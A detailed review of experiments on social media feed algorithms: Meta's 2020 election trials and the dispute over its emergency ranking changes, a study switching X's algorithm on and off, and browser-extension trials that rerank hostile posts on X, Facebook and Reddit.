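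The largest change in content was in political news, which seems to have dropped from 6.2% of the feed to 2.5%. Content from untrustworthy sources also declined. Iyer lists the 6.2% and 2.5% figures under untrustworthy sources, but the first matches Guess's baseline of about 6% for political news, and untrustworthy sources started below 3%.

Participants without reshares became worse at recognizing real events from the past week's news, by about 0.07 SD. Leaving Facebook lowered a similar measure by 0.098 SD in the same project, so reshares may account for much of what people learn about the news there. Guess attributes the decline to reshares carrying most of the political news on Facebook, with more of that news coming from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Removing all reshares therefore reduces accurate news more than it reduces misinformation. The decline was clear in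 the unweighted sample but less certain once the researchers weighted it to represent all users.

Polarization did not change significantly, and neither did any other political attitude the researchers measured. They had expected polarization to fall because reshared posts are often inflammatory.

### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

Critics also blame social media for echo chambers, in which people hear mostly from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) began by measuring how common these were. An internal Facebook classifier estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Friends scoring 0.4 or below counted as liberal and those scoring 0.6 or above as conservative. The scores for Pages and groups came from their audiences.

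The median American user got 50.4% of their feed from politically like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other political side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, so tens of millions of people were in echo chambers, though most users were not.

The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December with 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources as far down the feed as it could without leaving some feeds almost empty. This applied to all posts, not only political ones, so a conservative user would see fewer of a conservative aunt's holiday photos as well as fewer of her posts about the election.

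Like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2%. Sources from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and politically mixed or neutral sources rose more, from 25.6% to 35.9%. The reduction also cut uncivil content from 3.15% of the feed to 2.81%, and content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation from 0.76% to 0.55%.

Time spent on Facebook barely changed (−0.02 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.050 to 0.004). People partly made up for seeing fewer like-minded posts by commenting on or resharing a larger share of the ones they did see (an increase of 0.13 SD).

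Nyhan and colleagues found no significant effect on any of eight preregistered political outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth estimate was a 0.056 SD increase in how closely people's votes and opinions of candidates matched their ideology, meaning slightly more partisan views. None of the 272 preregistered comparisons between subgroups was significant after correction for multiple testing.

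One likely reason is that the change removed few political posts. A typical participant saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143, and political content makes up about 7% of the median user's feed. If the same share of the 51 missing posts was political, the treatment removed only three or four political posts a day. People could also still hear similar opinions on television or from friends.

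For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues tested only a reduction in like-minded content. They acknowledge that an increase might do harm even if a reduction does no good.

The same project tested political advertising. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the election. They studied 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram and found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

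### How large an effect the trials could have missed

The table compares the three feed changes on Facebook. "Cross-cutting" sources are those that lean toward the side the user opposes.

| | Default ranking | Chronological | No reshares | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Feed from cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
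| Content from untrustworthy sources | Baseline | Up 69% | Down | Down 28% |
| Time on Facebook | Baseline | Well down | Down about 5% | No significant change |
| Affective polarization | Baseline | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

In all three trials, the estimated effect on affective polarization was smaller than 0.03 SD, and the 95% confidence interval extended no more than about 0.03 SD on either side. This rules out an average effect larger than about 0.06 SD in either direction, which was equivalent to about 2 degrees on the feeling thermometer in the 2018 deactivation experiment. The bounds are looser for some other attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more across all eight of their outcomes.

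These results are precise, but the true effects may be too small for the experiments to detect. Leaving Facebook before the same election reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 SD. Changing the feed would probably do less than removing it, and the chronological feed trial had enough participants to detect only effects of about 0.032 SD or larger. Stray and colleagues' alternative rankers lowered their polarization index by 0.027 SD, also just below that limit, so their positive result is compatible with the null results from 2020.

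The trials are strong evidence against the idea that Facebook's ranking was making the average user several degrees more hostile to the other party over a few weeks, but they do not rule out an effect of half a degree or a degree. They also could not undo the effects of years of earlier use. Participants answered the surveys during and just after a bitter election, which Wagner thinks is probably when researchers are least likely to see polarization fall.

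### Missing results on wellbeing

Wellbeing was not among the main results of any of the three feed experiments. The project's findings on mood come from the deactivation experiments by Allcott and colleagues. Nyhan and colleagues had a rule to stop their trial before the election if certain measures of individual welfare changed much more than expected. The trial ran to the end, which suggests that nothing drastic happened but can't show whether people felt slightly better or worse.

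These trials would have been a good opportunity to test whether engagement ranking makes people unhappy, but the best-known ranking experiments have left that claim largely untested. Participants in the like-minded trial did not know which group they were in, so they had less reason to expect an improvement than people who knew they had quit Facebook. Such expectations were Meta's objection to Project Mercury. The chronological trial, with more than 40,000 people, would have been even more useful, but its published results concern politics, exposure and use.

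### The emergency changes to Facebook's ranking

While the trials were running, Meta made 63 emergency changes, which it called "break glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims of voter fraud and other inflammatory posts around the election. These measures altered the default ranking in the control groups' feeds. Guess and colleagues' paper on the chronological feed did not mention them.

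The public knows little about most of these measures. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes 12 of them from a leaked congressional memo he helped write. Facebook demoted posts that its classifiers judged likely to be hate speech or incitement, in proportion to the classifier's confidence. It similarly demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud, stopped on 30 November, and started again after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. Other measures demoted low-quality news publishers and stopped Facebook from recommending groups less than 21 days old. Meta withdrew several of the measures in late November or December, so the control group's feed probably changed more than once during the trial.

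Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimated how much this mattered. They used a separate Meta dataset on views of news links from over a thousand outlets, sorted by outside reliability ratings. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the temporary measures may account for a considerable part of that gap.

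A rough calculation shows how much might remain. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 views of untrustworthy content, so the ranked feed contained about 59. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked figure by 24% throughout the trial, ordinary ranking would have produced 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. But the drop began on 3 November and covered only 51 of the trial's 91 days. Averaged over the whole trial, the cut would be about 13%, and ordinary ranking would have produced about 68:

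| Assumption about the emergency measures | Views in ordinary ranked feed | Gap from chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 59 | 41% |
| 24% cut from 3 November | 68 | 32% |
| 24% cut throughout the trial | 78 | 22% |

On these figures, Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, though by a smaller margin. However, the calculation mixes two definitions, because Guess and colleagues classified the accounts that posted the content, while Bagchi and colleagues classified the news outlets it linked to. The calculation also assumes that the measures caused the whole drop and left the chronological feed unchanged. Bagchi and colleagues compared different periods without a control group, so other changes in the news may have contributed. They note that a surge in election misinformation might have increased their estimate of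 the drop.

Jackson reports that Guess's team stood by its process and results, and pointed out that it had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta did. The original paper had also said that a different ranking system might have given different results. That was a fair general warning, but readers could not have learned from it that the ranking had changed halfway through the trial.

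*Science* published the criticism on 26 September 2024. The same day, its editors Thorp and Vinson (2024) wrote in *Context matters in social media* that the studies showed how complicated such research is and that it needed even more attention. They described the default algorithm as presenting posts in the way "most likely to keep users on the site". But during much of the trial, Facebook also used the algorithm to suppress posts that might have kept people there.

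The emergency changes do not invalidate the randomization, because researchers compared both groups over the same weeks. The trial's results on time spent and attitudes are still valid as a comparison between a chronological feed and the ranked feed Facebook was running at the time. The deactivation experiments ended the day after the election, before most of the affected period.

The criticism undermines the claim that Facebook's normal ranking cuts exposure to untrustworthy content by 41%, so a regulator deciding whether to require chronological feeds in an ordinary year shouldn't rely on that figure. The results on attitudes are also harder to generalize, because people answered the post-election surveys while Facebook was suppressing some of the content most likely to divide them. If normal ranking is more polarizing than the version tested, the trial would have underestimated the benefit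 of switching it off.

A later experiment makes it less likely that misinformation accounts for much of this. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) describes a trial, published in *Science Advances* in July 2026, in which researchers cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months. They found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarization, even among people who had previously seen the most misinformation. Since a 70% cut had no measurable effect, the 24% cut in the control group's feed probably did not hide a large effect. The experiment is less informative about the emergency measures against hate speech and incitement, which did not target unreliable sources.

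Bagchi and colleagues also point out that preregistration could not have prevented the problem, because the researchers had fixed their analysis in advance but Meta had no obligation to register or announce changes to its algorithm. Munger (2025), in *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?*, sees a broader tension between estimating effects precisely and learning something that applies elsewhere. The 2020 trials measured small effects well, but only for the rankers that Facebook and Instagram ran for a few months in one unusual autumn.

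### The argument over company control

Meta's public account of the results caused the first dispute. Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that there was "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". According to The Dispatch, this wording was narrower than an earlier version. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Wagner, *Science* and some of the academics still objected that Meta was overstating or mischaracterizing the findings. Meta asked *Science* to add a question mark to its headline, "Wired to Split", and the journal refused.

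The word "alone" makes Clegg's sentence hard to dispute, because few serious researchers think social media is the only cause of polarization. The trials can't support the stronger claim that Facebook has no meaningful effect on political attitudes. Clegg also wrote that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence", which is hard to reconcile with Wagner's account of the feeds they could not test and the data they could not get.

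The argument continued in the journal PNAS in 2025, when Krause and colleagues criticized research collaborations with platforms. Freiling, one of the critics, says in University of Utah's *The elephant in the room for science communication* that nobody would accept such conflicts of interest in research on drugs or tobacco. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) defended research they had helped to lead in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They agreed that companies have too much power over access to data, but denied that the academics had given Meta control over how to code the variables.

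*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that the studies are hard to replicate because they relied on Meta's own classifiers and categories, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Both points are correct but limited. For example, Nyhan and colleagues used Facebook's classifiers to decide which sources were like-minded and which posts were uncivil.

But the main results on polarization depend much less on Meta's categories than the results on exposure do, because polarization was measured with survey questions. Guess and colleagues also did not need a political classifier to sort posts by time or remove reshares. Nyhan and colleagues did need one to apply their treatment, and if it misjudged many people's politics, the treatment would have been weaker and a null result more likely. They checked the classifier against users' own descriptions of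 their politics, and their results were similar when they excluded people it had placed near the middle.

There is also no evidence that Meta introduced the emergency measures to influence the research. False claims of fraud were spreading during the election, which gave the company an obvious reason to act. Bagchi and colleagues raise a more modest worry, that a company could improve its algorithm while researchers were studying it and outsiders might never know.

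A company can also influence research through the choice of people and questions. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* calls the 2020 project a "performative collaboration", one that serves a company's practical goals more than the pursuit of good research, and argues that Meta's power to approve designs could favour those likely to make it look good. Wagner observed that Meta ruled out new kinds of feed and that its researchers expected small effects from the experiments it allowed, which gives this argument some support. However, the team included longtime critics of the company, and many critics had themselves called for chronological feeds.

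The disclosures for the political-advertising study list previous research funding from Meta for six of the academics, including Stroud and Tucker. Ties like these are common in the field. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media in leading journals and found that 49% had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20% of the 295 papers disclosed an industry tie anywhere in their text, so fewer than half of the papers with such ties disclosed them.

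Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. Companies could be steering researchers toward user behaviour and away from product design, or the pattern could arise because researchers who study different subjects need different data. The three feed experiments are an exception, since they tested product design directly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' findings are a good reason to want independent replications, but they can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

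Such replications have become harder. Bagchi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Meta dataset they used had not been updated since 2022, and Jackson wrote that there was no similar partnership for the 2024 election.

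## Switching X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 trial of chronological feeds only moved Facebook and Instagram users away from a ranked feed, which many had used for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching X's algorithm both on and off. Turning it on shifted people's political opinions slightly to the right, while turning it off for people who were used to it had no detectable effect.

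### Two experiments in one

In 2023, X users could choose between a "For you" tab, which ranked posts and added some from accounts they didn't follow, and a chronological "Following" tab. Since anyone could switch tabs, the researchers didn't need X's cooperation. They used the polling company YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person to one of the tabs and paid $2.50 for sticking to it and completing a second survey. The study lasted about seven weeks between July and September, and 4,965 people finished it.

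Before the study, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default. Random assignment therefore left about half of the participants on the feed they already had:

| Feed before the study | Assigned to algorithmic feed | Assigned to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 580 (turned on) | 626 (no change) |
| Algorithmic | 1,918 (no change) | 1,841 (turned off) |

The researchers compared people within each row. The top row gives the effect of turning the algorithm on, and the bottom row gives the effect of turning it off. In the results below, positive numbers mean more engagement, more conservative opinions, more partisanship or lower wellbeing.

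| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 SD (p = 0.014) | −0.055 SD (p = 0.081) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 SD (p = 0.016) | 0.035 SD (p = 0.150) |
| Investigations into Trump are unacceptable | 0.083 SD (p = 0.026) | 0.000 SD (p = 0.992) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 SD (p = 0.007) | 0.007 SD (p = 0.773) |
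| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.124 SD (p = 0.004) | 0.017 SD (p = 0.453) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 SD (p = 0.824) | 0.002 SD (p = 0.883) |
| Lower wellbeing | 0.033 SD (p = 0.344) | 0.010 SD (p = 0.632) |

Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Issues that Republicans emphasize, such as inflation, immigration and crime, made up 42.5% of policy priorities among those who switched and 37.8% among those who stayed.

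The combined index is the best single result because it covers all the attitude questions in one test. A shift of 0.12 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Co-author Philine Widmer told Dolan (2026), in *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*, that the effects were small by the usual conventions but appeared after just seven weeks.

Opinions shifted on current issues, but party loyalty did not change. Judith Möller, a media researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, considers this typical of media effects, which more often change which issues people find important than their values or party identification. However, the opinion shifts seemed to occur among Republicans and independents, and the index of partisanship and polarization covered only 1,059 of the 2,659 people in that group. Democrats'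 views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

The wellbeing result partly fills the gap left by the Meta trials. For people who turned the algorithm off, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of about 0.03 SD to a decline of about 0.05 SD. The average X user therefore gained less from a chronological feed than the 0.06 SD that people gained by leaving Facebook in 2020. The result for turning the algorithm on is less precise and allows for a decline of up to 0.10 SD.

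### How followed accounts could make the effect last

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. An AI language model, Llama 3, then labelled 268,532 posts from each kind of feed by political leaning and type of account.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| News organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
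| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, as one would expect from engagement ranking. The largest political change was a drop of more than half in posts from news organizations. The share of conservative posts rose by only two or three percentage points.

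Gauthier and colleagues propose that the shift in opinions begins when the algorithm shows people posts by conservative activists they don't yet follow. Some people then follow the activists, whose posts also start appearing in their chronological feed. Long-time users of the algorithmic feed have already been through this process, so they keep seeing these activists' posts after turning the algorithm off.

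The researchers used the public follow lists of 2,387 participants to test whether the algorithm changed whom people followed. Turning the algorithm on increased people's tendency to follow conservative activists by 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.32). It had no significant effect on whether they followed liberal accounts or news outlets, even though the algorithm promoted liberal activists about as strongly as conservative ones. Turning the algorithm off did not significantly change whom people followed.

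The new follows also seem to have changed what people would see without the algorithm. At the end of the study, the extension recorded the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic one. Posts by conservative accounts were 9.0 percentage points more common in these feeds than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological tab. The difference is about three times the increase the algorithm itself produced, but the confidence interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and probably about 150 of them had started on the chronological feed.

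The sizes of these changes are also hard to reconcile. Turning the algorithm on raised the share of people who followed any conservative account by 3.7 percentage points, from 8.0% to 11.7%. Even if those extra people saw nothing but conservative posts, the average feed would gain only 3.7 points. For the gain to reach 9 points, people who already followed conservative accounts must have followed more of them, or the people who ran the extension must have been unusual.

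The experiment did not test whether the change in opinions lasts. The 580 people who had turned the algorithm on were still assigned to it when they answered the final survey, and nobody moved them back afterward. A Nature Asia summary therefore goes too far in describing the effects as enduring after the algorithm is gone. The feed data show that some of the new content would remain in people's feeds, and the researchers infer from this that the opinions would remain too. In T-invariant's *Social Networks*, co-author Ekaterina Zhuravskaya calls this a "ratchet effect" and acknowledges that the study can't show how long it lasts.

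### What this means for the Facebook result

The Meta trial tested only the effect of turning the algorithm off. If Facebook's ranking had already influenced which Pages and groups people followed, a chronological feed would have kept showing them those sources, which might explain why their opinions stayed the same. X users who turned the algorithm off didn't change their opinions either, so the results from the two platforms agree where the designs overlap.

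The same argument could explain why leaving Facebook had some political effects when changing the feed did not, since people who quit also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who left Facebook in 2020 may have been less likely to vote for Trump, which would match the direction of their own result.

But followed accounts can preserve an effect only if one already existed. Meta's trial mainly measured changes in polarization, and on X even turning the algorithm on did not change the combined index of polarization and partisanship. The X experiment is therefore a good reason to doubt that Facebook's null result rules out a past influence on people's policy opinions, but not a reason to think that ranking had made Facebook users more hostile to the other party.

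### How secure the difference is

Turning the algorithm on and turning it off may have had different effects because the two groups contained different kinds of people. Participants who were already using the chronological feed had rejected X's default. They were more likely than other participants to have a college degree (63% against 56%) and to use X for serious news (73% against 68%). The researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other and got similar results, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

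Describing these people as new to the algorithm is also questionable, because the algorithmic feed was the default and many of them had presumably used it before choosing the other tab. If a first exposure permanently changes whom people follow, some of that change should already have happened. The result makes more sense if they had used the algorithm only briefly, or if the 2023 version promoted different accounts from the version they had left.

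The split by starting feed may also not have been part of the original plan. Hodler (2023), in *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, registered a trial that would compare about 3,000 people on each feed, with wellbeing and political attitudes among the main outcomes. The public part of the registration does not mention separating people by the feed they started on, though some of the registration is private. Combining the published estimates shows how much this matters. About 24% of participants started on the chronological feed, so a simple comparison of everyone on the two feeds would have given roughly:

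0.24 × 0.124 − 0.76 × 0.017 ≈ 0.02 SD

The trial could not have distinguished an effect that small from zero, so the headline finding depends on splitting participants by their starting feed. The split makes sense because people who keep their old feed and people who change feeds are in different situations, and the researchers recorded the starting feed before assigning anyone. The gap between the two results is also larger than chance would usually produce. But Widmer told Dolan that the team had not expected such a one-sided pattern, so the finding needs a replication in which researchers predict the pattern in advance.

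The effect of turning the algorithm on may also be an overestimate, because that comparison included only 1,206 people. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, a trial this precise would reach significance only about one time in five, when chance raised the estimate above 0.08 SD. In the published reviews of Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), a referee warned that field experiments on algorithms usually find effects on attitudes well below 0.10 SD. The referee's example of a relatively large effect was a change in affective polarization of 0.03 to 0.06 SD among 17,635 people. An estimate of 0.12 SD is high for this field, even if opinions about the news are easier to change than feelings about parties.

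Noncompliance is less of a worry. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the researchers observed 89% compliance among those with the extension. Lapses would tend to shrink the measured effect, but at that rate they could not reduce a true reversal of 0.12 SD to the near-zero result for turning the algorithm off.

Möller was struck by how many people dropped out after being told to change feeds. Of those people, 22.7% dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who kept their feed, and the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Gauthier and colleagues recalculated their results under unfavourable assumptions about who had left, and concluded that dropout did not explain the findings.

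### Engagement or a preference for the right

The experiment took place more than six months after Elon Musk bought the platform and about a year before he endorsed Trump, so one might suspect that X was promoting its owner's politics. His ownership can't be the whole explanation, though, because an earlier audit found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company.

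In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues that the shift may be a by-product of competition for attention. He says the algorithm promotes whatever political content draws the most engagement, which on X in 2023 was conservative content. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid adds that demoting news leaves more room for radical voices, so the direction of the effect in another country would depend on who was most vocal there.

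Zhuravskaya told T-invariant that the experiment can't separate deliberate favouritism from the pursuit of engagement. She sees an indirect sign that engagement was the aim, because the algorithm promoted activists on both sides but users started following only the conservative ones. That would fit an algorithm that responds to what users find compelling. It doesn't explain why news posts became so much less common in the feed, which could reflect low engagement with news or a decision by the company.

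Angry replies may also affect what the algorithm shows. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes research suggesting that X shows people posts they disagree with because they reply to argue, and that this affects left-leaning users more. In the 2023 experiment, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds from 5.4% to 9.3%, but only from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Arguments could explain the larger rise for Democrats, but Democrats' opinions did not change. Zhuravskaya's explanation is that it is hard to persuade people of something they firmly believe is false.

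An owner can also influence an engagement-based ranker without changing its code. UMass' *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) reports that engagement with posts by Alice Weidel, the leader of the far-right AfD, jumped after Musk began promoting the party in December 2024. A ranker that rewards engagement could then have shown those posts to more people, which would make favouritism hard to distinguish from optimization for engagement, even with access to the code.

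A move to the right is not in itself a harm. Participants' chronological feeds contained more than twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, so a conservative could see the algorithm as a modest correction. But people of any politics could object that a company can shift opinions through a default setting users may never examine. Replacing news posts with posts from activists could also leave people less well informed. Möller, quoted by Leibniz-HBI, finds this particularly problematic because people on the algorithmic feed saw less content that journalists had checked. However, the main results concern people's opinions and priorities, not their factual knowledge, so they can't show whether the algorithm misled anyone.

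Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain that about 21% of American adults, or some 54 million people, use X, and that politicians and journalists spread its debates beyond the platform. Even a small shift could matter at that scale. But the 0.12 SD estimate can't be applied to all 54 million users, because it comes from active users who had chosen the chronological feed and then turned the algorithm on. Most users already had the algorithm on, and the experiment can't measure how much it had changed them beforehand.

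X's ranker has also changed since 2023. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* describes a newer version in which AI does most of the selection, using data that outsiders can't identify. Zhuravskaya suggests that researchers would need to build and control their own algorithm to find out which part of the change in content matters. They could then test promoting activists and demoting news separately, and see which one changed people's opinions.

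## Reordering feeds and hiding toxic posts

Experiments that switch people between a ranked and a chronological feed change many things at once and can test only the rankers that companies already run. Several teams have avoided both problems by using browser extensions, which let them apply their own ranker to a person's real feed, or target a single kind of post, without the platform's help.

In two of these trials, the altered feeds made Americans slightly less hostile toward the other party. In a third, people using an extension that hid toxic posts became more anxious and depressed, contrary to what critics of engagement ranking would expect.

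### How an extension takes over a feed

A browser extension is a small program that can read and change the web pages its user opens. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, compares the researchers' tool to an ad blocker. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, built one for X that worked in four steps:

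1. When someone opens X in a browser, the page asks X's server for posts and gets back a batch of about 35, including advertisements. The extension catches this batch before the page displays it and sends it to the researchers' server.
2. A small, fast language model picks out the political posts, which takes about half a second.
3. A larger language model, GPT-3.5, scores each political post for hostile content.
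4. The server reorders the batch and sends it back, and the page displays it as if it had come straight from X.

The process delayed the feed by about three seconds when people first opened it. A slow page might itself drive people away, so the researchers gave the control group the same delay.

A browser extension doesn't cover phone apps, and it captures only posts that the platform has already selected, so researchers who want to add posts must find them elsewhere. Piccardi and colleagues took the posts they added from other participants' feeds.

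### Ten days of more or less hostility on X

The study, which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, took place in July and August 2024, during the US presidential campaign. GPT-3.5 checked each political post for eight features:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for undemocratic candidates
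- support for political violence
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to mix with the other party's supporters
- rejection of facts that favour the other side

The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of them.

The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed. It multiplied a post's position by its score and by ten to set how many places the post dropped, so a post in fifth place with four hostile features dropped 200 places. People could still reach it if they kept scrolling. "We didn't remove anything," co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University, citing concerns about censorship. In the other experiment, with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts that X had recommended to other participants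 with the same politics.

After three days of normal use, participants saw the altered feeds for seven days. People in the first experiment saw 91% fewer hostile posts than their control group, and people in the second saw 23% more. The researchers surveyed everyone the day after the trial ended. They also measured feelings in the moment with short surveys in the feed, which used a slider from 0 to 100.

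| Change compared with control group, in points out of 100 (95% confidence interval) | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, day after the trial | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth toward the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
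| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

Each result from the day after is weak evidence alone, because its interval only just excludes zero. Together they are much stronger evidence, because the two experiments had different participants, who moved in opposite directions as the researchers had predicted. If both experiments measured the same effect, the combined estimate is about 2.3 degrees, with an interval from roughly 0.8 to 3.8.

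The changes in anger and sadness seem to have been brief. When the researchers asked afterwards how people had felt on social media over the past week, the groups did not differ significantly. Calm and excitement did not change even while people were scrolling.

Participants' expectations are a smaller problem here than in the deactivation experiments, because about 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made.

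The X trial also removed far more political hostility than the 2020 Facebook trial of like-minded sources, which probably took away only three or four political posts a day. Participants in the X trial saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 11% of them hostile before the intervention, so moving the hostile posts down removed roughly 15 a day. This may help explain why Piccardi and colleagues found a change in attitudes and Nyhan and colleagues did not. However, the result applies less widely because Piccardi and colleagues accepted only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political.

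The sizes of the two effects are hard to reconcile. Cutting hostile posts by 91% warmed people's feelings by 2.1 degrees, so if each post had the same effect, a 23% increase should have cooled them by only about 0.5 degrees. The added posts may have been harsher than average, since the researchers drew them from the 100 highest-scoring posts available. The mismatch could also be due to chance, because the interval for the experiment that added posts includes a fall of 0.5 degrees.

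The 2024 preprint reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. But the repost rate was 0.46% in the group shown fewer hostile posts and 0.74% in the control group. A difference that large would matter to a company, but the trial was too small to tell whether it was real. Political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile political posts did not get more than other political posts.

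These results are good evidence that hostile posts change how readers feel about the other party, at least until the next day. The evidence that engagement ranking favours such posts comes from other studies, mainly Milli and colleagues' comparison of Twitter timelines.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X, and tested five rankers over a much longer period. They chose two of the rankers themselves and held a contest for the other three. About 1,400 people got each ranker, and about 2,700 in the control group kept the platforms' own order.

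The **Uprank Bridging** ranker moved constructive posts and comments up. Classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit, scored each text for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The ranker sorted texts by the average of the six scores.

**Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** started from the same average and subtracted two penalties. One was for manipulative language, such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage. The other was for insults, threats, attacks on people's identity and a high toxicity score, which estimates the share of human raters who would call a text rude enough to drive people out of a conversation. The formula was:

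Score = constructive − ½ × manipulative − ½ × toxic

Two invented posts show the difference:

| Post | Constructive | Manipulative | Toxic | Score without penalties | Score with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A moving story about a hospital visit that ends by blaming "the idiots who voted for this" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| A polite question about school funding | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

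The first ranker would put the hospital story on top, and the second would put it below the question.

**Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that the language model GPT-4o had judged politically surprising. One example in the model's instructions was a report that Texas produces more solar power than California. The ranker alternated between liberal and conservative posts.

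**Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political or social issues with other such posts likely to appeal to both parties. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated, on a five-point scale, how valuable and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. To qualify, a post needed an estimated score of at least three for each side. The researchers did not systematically check these estimates against human judgments.

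**Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news organizations, matched to topics the person had been seeing. A quarter came from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from the centre. The inserted posts made up no more than 15% of a person's daily posts.

In the table, negative numbers mean less polarization but a worse experience. The experience index combines questions about whether people learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, saw something bad for the world or had a negative experience on each platform.

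| Ranker | Polarization (95% confidence interval) | Reported experience | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 SD (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 SD | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 SD (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 SD | −0.37 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 SD (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064 SD | −0.46 | +0.36 |
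| Diverse Approval | −0.011 SD (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 SD | +0.06 | −0.51 |
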